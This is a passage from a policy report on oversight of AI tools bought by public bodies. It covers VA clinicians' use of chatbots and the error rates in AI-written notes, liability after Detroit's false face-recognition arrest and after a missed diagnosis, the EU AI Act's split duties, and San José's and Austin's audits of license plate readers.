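VA's public reply also relied on clinicians' judgment. Its press secretary told Nextgov/FCW in January that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. This offers some protection, because a draft note is not a treatment decision and clinicians are supposed to correct it. But they are supposed to correct the scribe's drafts too, and VA still decided that the scribe needed safeguards. Human checking is also unreliable. U.S. Medicine cites a Stanford report on clinical AI which found that clinicians who saw flawed AI recommendations became significantly less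 accurate in their diagnoses.

### What the error rates measure

The inspectors had no error rates for VA's own chatbots, so they cited a study of AI-written notes, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The inspectors' report gives a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of those hallucinations major, and an omission rate of 3.5%, with 17% of those omissions major. A hallucination here is a statement in the note that nothing in the consultation supports. A major error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

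It would be easy to read this as 1.5 bad notes in every hundred. But the study counted sentences, and it counted different sentences for each kind of error:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note (450 notes) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

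An average note had about 29 sentences, so a small error rate per sentence adds up. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and almost two major omissions for every three notes. The errors were unevenly spread, so the share of notes with a major error would be lower than these averages suggest. The omission rate is also hard to interpret because the transcripts include small talk that no note should contain. The software must have left out more than 3.45% of the medically relevant sentences.

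These averages are a poor estimate for VA. Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, a company developing such software, and were trying to improve it. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly on mock consultations, and some of their methods worked badly. In one experiment, the software listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations. Without that batch, the average falls from about one in five notes to one in seven. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old. Doctors wrote the notes in another batch, which had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's notes but fewer omissions, so a chatbot's draft is not necessarily worse than a doctor's own note.

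The more useful finding for VA is that the number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. With the same model, one of the best prompts produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, while the method that listed facts first produced 25 major hallucinations. VA's clinicians were writing their own prompts or borrowing them from a library that nobody had checked. Their error rate could have been close to the best result or the worst, and VA had no data to show which.

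The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to help go through interview transcripts and documents. They used prompts that peers had reviewed and tested, then compared the output with the originals. They judged this was not a high-impact use because the AI's output was not the main basis for any decision.

### 180,000 reports and none about AI

The Joint Patient Safety Reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

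Chatbots may still have caused errors without being identified as the cause, because the form had no category for AI and VA had no way to mark which notes a chatbot had drafted. If a chatbot left a penicillin allergy out of a note and another doctor later prescribed penicillin, a nurse who caught the mistake would probably report a medication error without knowing that software had written the note. The safety center's AI lead told the inspectors that staff might file a report under the patient's outcome and never identify the chatbot's role. "We don't have the best answer yet," the lead said.

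The safety center had noticed the problem and in 2025 asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but no decision followed. Although VA could give all its clinicians a chatbot, it needed another department's cooperation to change the form.

The center had little more success inside VA. Its AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office, which houses the AI institute, and said other attempts at contact had not led to a joint working group. The leaders of the two AI teams did not coordinate with the center when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use. "Patient safety should be involved … even for awareness," the lead said.

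A single department can hold both powers and still have an oversight gap between its offices. The AI teams knew that clinicians were using the chatbots on patients' records, and VA could have applied the high-impact label at any time. The safety center knew how to find patterns in errors but had no data on the chatbots' errors. If a chatbot put a false statement in someone's chart, neither office was likely to hear of it. VA failed the first step of the three-step test, while FEMA had failed the last step with its planning tool.

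### Why leaders left the risk with clinicians

VA's leaders said they were following federal guidance. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this was consistent with OMB's April 2025 memo on AI use, which told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that held back innovation. When the memo came out, Worthington had told colleagues in an email obtained by the ACLU (2025) that it kept many of the old requirements but overall meant "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster". VA leaders later told Congress that they meant to "aggressively deploy" AI, according to U.S. Medicine.

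But the same memo requires safeguards in proportion to the risks. OMB also tells agencies to plan how to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly, which requires measuring its performance. OMB's "lowest appropriate level" refers to the official who signs off on a tool's risk after testing and an impact assessment. VA left the risk to individual clinicians, who had neither test results nor an impact assessment.

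There was a good case for moving fast. Users reported saving two to three hours a week with VA GPT, and clinicians could spend some of that time with patients. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* reports that Kimberly McManus, the acting chief AI officer, has argued that not deploying technology also carries a risk. If VA had banned the chatbots from clinical work, some staff might have turned to free public ones that don't protect patients' data.

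The leaders also considered some safeguards impractical. They were partly right, because nobody can test every use of a general chatbot in advance. But 73 of the 79 clinical prompts were for writing or summarizing. VA could have tested a few good prompts for those two tasks, offered them to everyone and left the chatbots' other uses alone.

### After the January warning

VA made some changes within weeks of the January memo. It gave the safety center a place on VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee. VHA announced a workgroup on AI in health care, which the AI institute and the chief AI officer's team now co-chair, giving their partnership the formal structure it had lacked. The safety center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system. It also planned to teach staff to report AI errors and to have investigators consider AI when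 looking for the root cause of an incident.

In June the inspectors made three recommendations to the under secretary for health:

1. Review how staff use the chatbots, and define which clinical uses to allow, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related incidents.

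The under secretary, John Bartrum, accepted the second and third recommendations and agreed with the first only "in principle". But in his action plan he promised guidance requiring performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with penalties for staff who misuse the tools. VA set a target of April 2027 for all three recommendations, 15 months after the first warning, and did not plan to pause clinical use until then.

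The recommendations went to an official who could not give orders to the technology office, so progress depends on the joint workgroup. Kime (2026) reported in *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* that Bartrum then left on July 6, after less than seven months in the job, and that Lee Payne, a physician and retired Air Force general, became acting under secretary. McManus was also in an acting role, so temporary officials were leading both sides of the partnership.

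The VA Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as open in July. Meanwhile, the medical AI scribe was going through the slower process. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that VA was seeking a department-wide contract for it.

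## Whom can an injured person hold responsible?

VA's leaders held clinicians responsible for what they did with a chatbot. A court would not have to accept that division of blame, and an injured person can ask it to look at everyone involved. Suppose police wrongly arrest one person after face recognition software matches a photo to the wrong face, and a hospital treats another person too late because its software missed a serious illness. In the United States, each faces a different set of rules:

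| Possible defendant | What the arrested person must prove | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Person who used the tool | The officer had no good grounds for the arrest, and earlier rulings made that clear | The doctor fell below a competent standard, and this caused the harm |
| Institution | The city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the arrest | An employee was negligent, or the hospital itself was |
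| Body that approved the purchase | Council members are immune; the city is liable only if the harm was an obvious result | Usually the same as for the hospital |
| Vendor | The software was defective or the company was negligent | The same, and that a doctor's own judgment was not the real cause |

### Suing over a false face match

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a store in 2018. They sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams. Detroit police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had watched the same video but had not been in the store that day.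 A detective used the result to get an arrest warrant. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

In April 2021 Williams sued the detective, the city and the police chief. People usually bring such cases under Section 1983, a federal law that lets them sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state or local power.

An arrest requires probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. A warrant normally protects the officer, because a judge has already approved the grounds. The officer can lose that protection by deliberately or recklessly leaving out facts that would have led the judge to refuse the warrant. Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective had left out facts showing that the match and the lineup were unreliable. This allegation also helped against qualified immunity,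 which protects officers unless earlier rulings had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Few courts had ruled on face recognition, but the rule against misleading a judge was decades old.

In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city is liable when its officers violate someone's rights only if the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, and courts normally require a pattern of similar earlier violations. The first person a new tool harms therefore tends to have the weakest claim against the city, since later victims can cite that person's case.

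Williams's lawyers argued that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had not trained officers in its dangers. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that general policies on technology and arrests had guided officers at the time, and that it wrote a specific policy afterward.

The people who approve a purchase are harder to hold responsible. Council members have absolute immunity for their votes. The city can be liable for a council's decision, but in *Bryan County v. Brown* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to hold a county liable for a sheriff's careless hiring of a deputy who then injured someone. The plaintiff had to show that this kind of injury was a plainly obvious consequence of the hiring. A council that buys face recognition without asking about its errors is similarly careless, and the city would argue that a detective's misuse of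 a match was not a plainly obvious consequence of the purchase.

Section 1983 doesn't allow damages claims against state agencies either. The Supreme Court ruled this in a 1989 case against the Michigan State Police, which later ran the search in Williams's case. A plaintiff could still sue individual state employees, but they would probably argue that they only supplied a lead. The software company could argue something similar, since its product returns possible matches and a detective decided what to do with one.

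### What Detroit agreed to

The two sides settled in June 2024, more than four years after the arrest. Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The agreement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), contains no admission of liability. No court ruled on whether the city's lack of a policy had violated Williams's rights, so later plaintiffs have no ruling to cite.

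Williams did get a set of rules that a jury could not have awarded, aimed at nearly every mistake in the case. Police may now use face recognition only to investigate homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion, which rules out shoplifting. Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may view a photo lineup. Before police hold one, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect. Police cannot make an arrest based on a match and a successful lineup without further independent, reliable evidence.

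The rules also make it harder for an officer to omit a match's weaknesses from a warrant request. The officer must attach a report containing a warning that the result is not an identification, a description of flaws in the image, and the date of the matching photo. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on the match, and two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. Police and prosecutors must also tell defense lawyers when they used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public. The department treats any violation as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

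Detroit's police must report every week to the city's Board of Police Commissioners on how many face recognition searches they ran, for which crimes and with what results. They must also tell the board about software upgrades, planned changes to the contract and confirmed violations. Such reports would have helped Milwaukee's commission, whose vice chair learned only at a public meeting that the police were still borrowing searches. Detroit's board must approve any change to the face recognition policy, so it can act on what it learns.

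The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and until then the police may not propose weaker protections. After that, the board could approve looser rules. Only the parties to the case can ask the court to enforce the agreement. Anyone else whom police arrest in breach of the rules would need to file a new lawsuit, and breaking a department's own rule does not in itself violate the Constitution.

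Detroit also had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found no independent evidence, it had to notify the prosecutor. The agreement did not require the police to publish the audit or contact the people they had arrested. Someone who had pleaded guilty after a false match would therefore depend on the prosecutor to act.

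### San Francisco's right to sue

Williams could sue only after his arrest, but San Francisco's surveillance ordinance allows a lawsuit before anyone is hurt, when a department skips a step the law requires. As the Board of Supervisors passed it in June 2019, the ordinance let any person ask a court to order the city to comply, after giving the city written notice and 30 days to correct the problem. Plaintiffs could sue only the city, and if they won, they could recover attorney's fees but no damages. The supervisors revised the section later that year, but the 30-day condition remained, as a passage quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) shows.

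Secure Justice, the civil rights group that also reviewed the Los Altos plate records, sent the police such a notice on June 9, 2023. The group alleged that they had missed the law's deadline for submitting policies on tools they already owned, and in its later lawsuit put the number of such tools at 42. The police posted their reply, *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (San Francisco Police Department, 2023), 31 days after the notice. They wrote that the Committee on Information Technology had set the timetable, and that meeting the original deadline would have meant processing more than 180 impact reports and 180 policies from 32 departments in about six months. The committee had three full-time employees at the time.

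The police promised to add three policy writers and submit one new policy a month from August 2023. At that rate, covering 42 tools would have taken until January 2027, though one policy can cover several tools. The police's explanation and the committee's complaint about its own staffing were both reasonable, but residents still had no policies.

Secure Justice sued in July 2024. KALW (2024) reported that the suit also accused the police of getting around the city's face recognition ban by asking neighboring agencies to run searches, and of omitting some cases from their annual reports. The police had admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The case was ongoing in fall 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco, more than two years after a notice that gave the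 city 30 days.

In an earlier suit, filed in 2020, activists challenged police use of a business district's cameras to watch protests against police violence. The court threw out the case before trial, and they lost again on appeal. The city's *Respondents Brief* (2023) relied on the clause that lets departments keep using existing tools until the supervisors approve a policy. That clause could also limit what Secure Justice wins, because a court might order the police to submit the missing policies without ordering them to stop using the tools. The clause should help the city less on face recognition, which the ordinance bans outright.

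In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed ending the award of attorney's fees. He argued that the fees encouraged baseless suits that had already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that Secure Justice's director had helped write the law the group now hoped to profit from. EFF replied that residents can't enforce the law without lawyers, and that officials often lack the resources or the will to enforce rules against their colleagues. Dorsey's conflict-of-interest point is fair, but only plaintiffs who win receive fees. The city's costs in the 2020 case, which the plaintiffs lost, came from defending itself, and Dorsey's proposal would not have prevented them.

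A right to sue is also less useful if residents can't find out what departments are doing. In July 2026 the supervisors passed an ordinance that reduced or removed many reporting requirements across the city code, according to Mission Local (2026). Four members voted against it.

### Suing over a missed diagnosis

A patient can more easily make a claim against the institution. At most American hospitals, the patient would sue for malpractice under state law and would have to prove that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Another doctor usually has to testify about that standard of care. The lack of an alert from the software is a weak defense, because doctors have to examine their patients either way. But if a competent doctor could also have missed the illness, the claim against the doctor fails.

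Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose a patient with sepsis had a 45% chance of surviving with prompt treatment, but a delay cut it to 30% and the patient died. Under the traditional rule, the family must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient. A 45% chance falls short of that, so they recover nothing. Some states compensate for the lost chance of survival. In one common version, a family with $1 million in losses would receive 15% of that, or $150,000, because the delay cut the chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

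A hospital, unlike a city, is automatically liable for its employees' negligence at work. Many doctors are independent contractors, which complicates this. But many states also hold hospitals liable for their own failures, such as using unsafe equipment or not enforcing adequate policies. A patient could argue that a hospital was negligent in this way if it licensed a sepsis model and never checked it.

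This kind of liability could discourage hospitals from checking their models, because a hospital that finds its model misses most cases and keeps using it has created evidence against itself. Many states protect internal quality reviews from disclosure in lawsuits so that staff will be candid. This probably works, but it can also keep the best evidence from an injured patient.

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, VA patients sue the United States instead of the doctor, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The Act bars claims over officials' policy choices. That exception could well protect the decision to give clinicians chatbots without testing the tools, while leaving the government liable for a doctor who failed to check a note.

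A patient must first learn that software was involved. Detroit's settlement addresses this problem for criminal defendants, but no general federal rule requires hospitals to tell patients that a model scored them.

### The software maker and the federal civil rights rule

A patient can also sue the company that made the software, usually for selling a defective product or for negligence. Courts have often treated software as a service, and the stricter rules on defective products may not apply to services. The company can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then made an independent decision. The patient would need details of the model's training and testing, which the company is likely to call trade secrets. Supreme Court rulings block many state-law claims against makers of devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but most AI devices go through a lighter review that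 gives their makers much less protection.

Federal civil rights law helps an injured person only if the tool's failure involved discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper flowcharts. From May 1, 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

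The rule puts the duty on the hospital even if a vendor developed the model. Regulators said that when they judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, they would consider its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told it. A small hospital that received no information from its vendor could therefore have a good defense, which would leave the patient without a remedy against either one.

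Administrations rewrote the Section 1557 rules in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so a patient's legal position may depend on the year of the injury. A model that misses illness equally often in every group doesn't breach the rules.

### Who pays under the contract

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other. The clause doesn't determine whom an injured person can sue. If a city pays $300,000 to someone its police wrongly arrested, an indemnity clause may let the city recover some of that from the vendor.

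A buyer who accepts standard terms often gets little or no such promise. They commonly provide the software "as is", make the customer responsible for checking its output, and cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If a city employee's $20-a-month subscription led to a $300,000 loss, the vendor would owe at most $240 and the city would bear the rest. Some terms also require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues over the customer's use. Federal contracting rules make open-ended promises of this kind unenforceable against federal agencies, but many cities have to negotiate to remove them. Johnson and colleagues found that cities skip that negotiation for small purchases.

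A full indemnity from the vendor might not be better for the public, since a police department that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to train its officers. A sensible clause would make each party pay for losses from what it controls. The vendor would cover changing a setting without permission or overstating the system's accuracy, and the buyer would cover misuse by its staff. But this works only if someone can prove who did what. In Mountain View, where no log showed who had turned on data sharing, such a clause would have been nearly useless.

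### Europe's separate duties

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties in advance for both the *provider*, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The Act classifies face recognition searches of recorded video as high-risk, along with diagnostic software that needs an outside review as a medical device.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. It also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based "solely" on the output of a face search. A European detective who added a poor lineup to a false match could claim not to have relied solely on the software. Detroit's rule is stricter, since a match and a lineup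 together are still not enough.

Under Article 25, a buyer becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over the necessary technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool could become the provider in this way. The vendor would normally remain the provider if the hospital only did local training that the vendor had planned for and assessed in advance.

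Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's rights before first using them. It covers police face searches but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The article therefore gives less protection to the patient with the missed diagnosis than to the person police arrested.

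The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as police face searches, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

### Does naming both parties help?

Giving each party its own duties closes one common gap, because neither can say monitoring was wholly the other's job. The deployer must also pass on what it learns, which American hospitals have to do only if their contracts or regulators require it. But the Act mainly leads to fines, which go to the state. Each country decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities, so a police force might face no fines. An injured person has to claim compensation under other laws, where the two sets of duties let each defendant blame the other. The hospital can say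 the vendor's instructions were unclear, and the vendor can say the hospital didn't follow them.

The EU has made it easier for the patient to win that argument against the vendor. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier, so a patient harmed by careless use of sound software still depends on national law.

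In the United States, how much an injured person recovers depends partly on how the state divides damages. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the hospital 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, but the vendor is bankrupt. In some states the hospital pays only its share, and the patient loses $400,000. Others let the patient collect the full amount from the hospital, which then has to pursue the vendor. The second rule can be harsh on a hospital that was only slightly at fault, but the hospital chose the vendor and could have asked for proof of insurance before signing, while the patient had no say in the contract.

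## Which ways of joining purchase and use have worked?

Lawsuits usually follow an injury. Cities, hospitals and health services have also tried to connect the people who buy an AI tool with the people who run it, so that someone can correct misuse before it leads to a lawsuit.

No study of the mechanisms described here has shown a fall in harm, such as fewer wrongful stops or missed diagnoses, which would be the best evidence that they work. The weakest evidence is that somebody adopted a rule. It is stronger evidence if the rule led someone to find a misuse or a fault, and stronger still if people then changed what they did. A fall in harm is hard to show partly because a city that starts reading its access logs finds more misuse than it did before, so recorded misuse can rise even when actual misuse is falling.

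San Francisco's experience is a warning against relying on the weakest grade. In September 2026 the city kept its plate readers and tightened the rules on them, according to KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*. But Sturm (2026) pointed out in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* that similar rules were already in force when the questionable searches took place.

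Changes in practice are easier to document than reductions in harm. VA gave its patient safety center a seat on an AI subcommittee within weeks of the inspector general's warning, and San Diego's council ended its license plate reader program, but neither change is evidence that fewer people were harmed.

### A purchasing system that waits for a review

Refusing a vendor costs a city least before it owes the vendor any money. If the purchasing system holds a contract until someone has reviewed the AI in it, the reviewer can reject the AI at almost no cost. This repairs the last step of the three-step test, a power that someone can actually use. The reviews also leave the city with a list of the tools it has bought, which makes later misuse easier to notice.

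Johnson and colleagues found the two parts of such a system in different cities. One had built a review into its purchasing software, and in the other the technology director could refuse a purchase. The best evidence that this mechanism changes practice is that the director refused a secretive vendor. The city's policy had already classed the vendor's answer as unacceptable, so the director didn't have to persuade the department that wanted the product.

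It is still one refusal, described by the person who made it. The analyst in the city with the built-in review did not say how much the review had missed. A city could roughly estimate this by comparing the system's list with its card payments and the services that staff computers connect to.

The review also has to come at a step departments can't avoid. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that most departments it tested had skipped some steps of the surveillance law's approval procedure, such as posting documents on their own websites. The auditors thought this did little harm, because the city's ordinary process for passing a law repeated most of the procedure's steps. Departments couldn't avoid that process, because the Board of Supervisors had to approve their policies.

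Purchasing reviews mainly fail to catch AI that arrives without a purchase, such as through free accounts or vendors' updates. Six of the 19 employees that Johnson and colleagues interviewed described struggling to disable AI features that a vendor had added to software their city depended on. Adding features this way involves no new contract, so it doesn't trigger a review.

### San José's risk tiers

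San José, California, sorts each proposed use of a technology by risk to decide how much scrutiny it needs. Its Digital Privacy Office looks at whether the use would help people or punish them, how sensitive and identifying the data are, and whether people get notice and can consent. The office usually approves a low-risk use after a brief review. For a medium-risk use, the department writes a use plan (the city's name for a use policy), and the public can comment on it. A high-risk use also requires meetings with residents, a privacy review posted online, and evaluation by the City Manager's Office and then the City Council. The office can reject a use or limit what data the department collects.

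The risk tiers help with the middle step of the test, informing a body that has power to act. San Diego's council had 54 technologies to consider in one meeting, and a council that sees only the high-risk ones has time to read about them. Tiering requires more staff, however. San José has four full-time employees and one part-timer for this work, while San Francisco has one staff member.

A tier is reliable, however, only if the description of the tool's use is accurate. San José's guidance gives improving intersection safety as an example of a beneficial purpose. San Diego promoted its streetlight cameras partly as a way to learn about traffic, but they became a police tool. A privacy office that had sorted the cameras by their original purpose would have needed someone to tell it when the police started using them, so that it could sort them again. The only evidence for the tiers is that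 San José adopted them. Nobody has compared the misuse of tools there with misuse in a city that treats every tool alike.

### Checks of the police's access logs

The privacy office also checks how departments follow their plans, and there is better evidence on this. San José's plan for its license plate readers lists the authorized uses and requires an annual report. According to the city's *Annual Usage Report for Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), the cameras read plates about 264 million times in 2023 and sent police 167,014 alerts. The privacy officer reviewed all the access logs, found the police in compliance, and confirmed that everyone who had used the data worked for a California law enforcement agency. The city had reached the same finding for the last five months of 2022.

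This fixes the first step, learning of a misuse, and the checker works outside the police department, unlike the auditors in San Diego. The check found that some officers had typed a phrase such as "Stolen Vehicle" where the case number belonged, and the privacy officer recommended more training.

The office also tested the software's accuracy, which city IT reviews seldom cover. Of the 358 plate readings it checked, 317 (89%) were correct. The rate fell to 81% on cloudy or rainy nights, though that figure comes from only 26 readings. Police therefore have to look at the plate themselves before acting on an alert.

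It did the same kind of work on gunshot detection. San José's report for 2023 sorted 270 alerts:

| Period in 2023 | Alerts | Real gunshots | False alarms | Duplicate or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 to July 7 | 129 | 61 (47%) | 42 (33%) | 26 (20%) |
| July 8 to December 31 | 141 | 111 (79%) | 9 (6%) | 21 (15%) |

False alarms fell from a third of alerts to about one in sixteen. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured improvement, and it matters because a false alarm can send armed officers to a street where nothing has happened. But the report doesn't give a figure for shots the system missed, so the vendor could have achieved the same result by making the sensors less sensitive. The numbers also don't show whether the city's monitoring caused the change.

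The log checks have clearer limits. In 2023 the privacy officer mainly worried about whether every user belonged to an approved California agency. According to Briefly's *San Jose latest city to face questions*, other California agencies later searched San José's data, apparently on behalf of federal authorities. Those users would have passed the test because they worked for California agencies. The checks are also slow. A report dated May 2024 covered a search from January 2023, 16 months earlier.

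That delay matters most when someone is in danger. KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data* reports that San José fired an officer for tracking a woman who had accused his relative of domestic violence, and that he made the searches off duty on a personal device. A yearly review could have documented those searches, but probably too late to protect her. The mayor and vice mayor responded to the case in September 2026 by calling for more audits and asking the state for criminal penalties.

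### What the San José lawsuit tests

Even a perfect check of the logs can show only whether police followed the city's rules, and those rules may be bad. San José kept license-plate data for a year until the police chief, Paul Joseph, asked the council to cut this to 30 days and to ban cameras from recording vehicles at houses of worship and reproductive health clinics, according to Briefly's *San Jose police rein in license-plate reader policies as surveillance-tech debate rages*. The privacy officer had found police in compliance with the older rules, but residents worried about privacy and immigration enforcement pushed for new ones.

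Two nonprofits that serve immigrant and Muslim residents have challenged the rules in court, arguing that police need a warrant to search plate reader records. San José had nearly 500 plate readers by late 2025, up from 149 at the end of 2023, according to EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025). On October 2, 2026, a county judge dismissed the case, following an earlier appeals court decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*).

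In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker (2026), replied that the judge had ignored US Supreme Court rulings, including one from June 2026, on how much a collected record of a person's movements reveals. The plaintiffs have appealed, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026), and a separate federal case continues.

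The case was about whether the constitution requires more than the city already does, so the city's win doesn't show that its oversight works. If the plaintiffs win on appeal, a judge would have to approve at least some searches in advance, which is a much earlier check than a report 16 months later. Requiring approval would also slow routine searches, such as those for a stolen car, and police would reasonably object that most searches are routine.

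### Contract terms that cities share

San José also started the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares documents for buying AI. Vendors use its fact sheet to report what data they trained a model on, how they tested it and how well it performed. Its template contract addendum requires the vendor to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the tool. On paper, these terms repair all three steps, since the city can look for faults, the vendor must respond to incidents, and the city has a contractual right to have the tool fixed without cancelling the contract.

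A small city that cannot afford its own AI lawyer can also copy the text for free. Johnson and colleagues found that several cities had adopted some of it, though most planned to pick the items that mattered most to them. Picking items makes sense for each city but is probably bad for cities as a group. A vendor has a reason to rewrite its standard contract if hundreds of governments make the same demand, but it can refuse them one at a time if each asks for a different selection.

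Vendors often refused to give cities the information they asked for. Some cited intellectual property to avoid completing the fact sheet, and others would not say whether residents' data would train their models or how accuracy varied between demographic groups. A refusal is useful information only to a buyer who can drop the product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city can replace its meeting software in a week or two, but it can't easily replace its office suite or payroll system.

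Even when vendors provide performance figures, cities can struggle to judge them. A privacy specialist whose city had requested such figures asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" The coalition's documents let each city set its own acceptable error rate because cities differ in how much risk they will take. Vendors also test on their own private data, so a city can't compare two vendors' figures.

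The evidence mostly shows that cities adopted the coalition's terms. In one case, the supplier of an autonomous drone system disclosed where it worked badly, so the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. Johnson and colleagues offer this as an example of a good vendor and don't attribute it to the terms. The case also predates any test of what happens when a vendor breaks them.

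### Austin's audits of its plate readers

Austin, Texas, used two layers of checks on its police license plate readers. The city council suspended an earlier program in 2020, then allowed a one-year trial in 2022 on conditions. Police had to delete data after seven days unless they needed it for an investigation, and could stop drivers only over listed types of crime. The police department's Risk Management Unit had to audit the program every quarter, and the council ordered the city auditor, who reports to the council, to check those audits.

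The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers the program's first nine months, from March to December 2024. Police estimated that the cameras made about 75 million scans, which produced 13,122 matches with lists of wanted vehicles, 165 arrests and the recovery of one missing or endangered person. The auditors read all 286 forms officers filled in after stopping or trying to stop a car because of a match, and found no unjustified stops.

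The count of zero unjustified stops is the closest these cases come to evidence about harm from police searches, but it relied on forms the officers wrote and would have missed any stop an officer never recorded. The police and the auditors had also agreed to count a match as wrong only if it led to an improper stop. If a camera misread a plate and the officer noticed before pulling the car over, the match did not count as an error. San José's readers, from the same main vendor, misread about one plate in nine, so some of Austin's 13,122 matches were probably misreadings.

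The outside auditors found faults, some of which show why a police unit shouldn't be the only one checking. Some officers had searched the database without giving a case number or a clear reason. Risk Management learned only late in the city's audit that a police intelligence center had shared plate data three times, with the state police, a county sheriff and the fire department. Because the auditors asked for outcomes, police had to file public records requests with prosecutors to find out what had happened to the people they arrested.

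The council's privacy rule made the council's audit harder. The system deleted scans after seven days, so police had to save anonymous totals every week, and they missed some weeks. The auditors therefore could not verify the number of scans by Flock, the main vendor. Police said Flock had told them it would keep these totals for 30 days. Police have received complete data every week since November 2024. In April 2025 they added a required field in which officers choose a reason for each search from a list that matches the council's rules, and asked Flock to require a case number as well.

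These are changes in practice, and few other mechanisms have produced changes as well documented. They fix the first step, because a log with reasons and case numbers is much easier to check. An officer can still choose a false reason when the field is required.

Austin also appears to have controlled outside access well, though its audit may not have confirmed this. Other agencies couldn't search the data directly. They had to send a form, sign a nondisclosure agreement and follow the council's rules on which crimes justify a search. Only three agencies made requests in nine months, and the paperwork put others off. Mountain View also required approval but unknowingly let in hundreds of agencies. The Austin auditors don't list checking Flock's record of outside searches among their methods, so other agencies may have searched the data without making a request.

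### The advice to change Austin's contract

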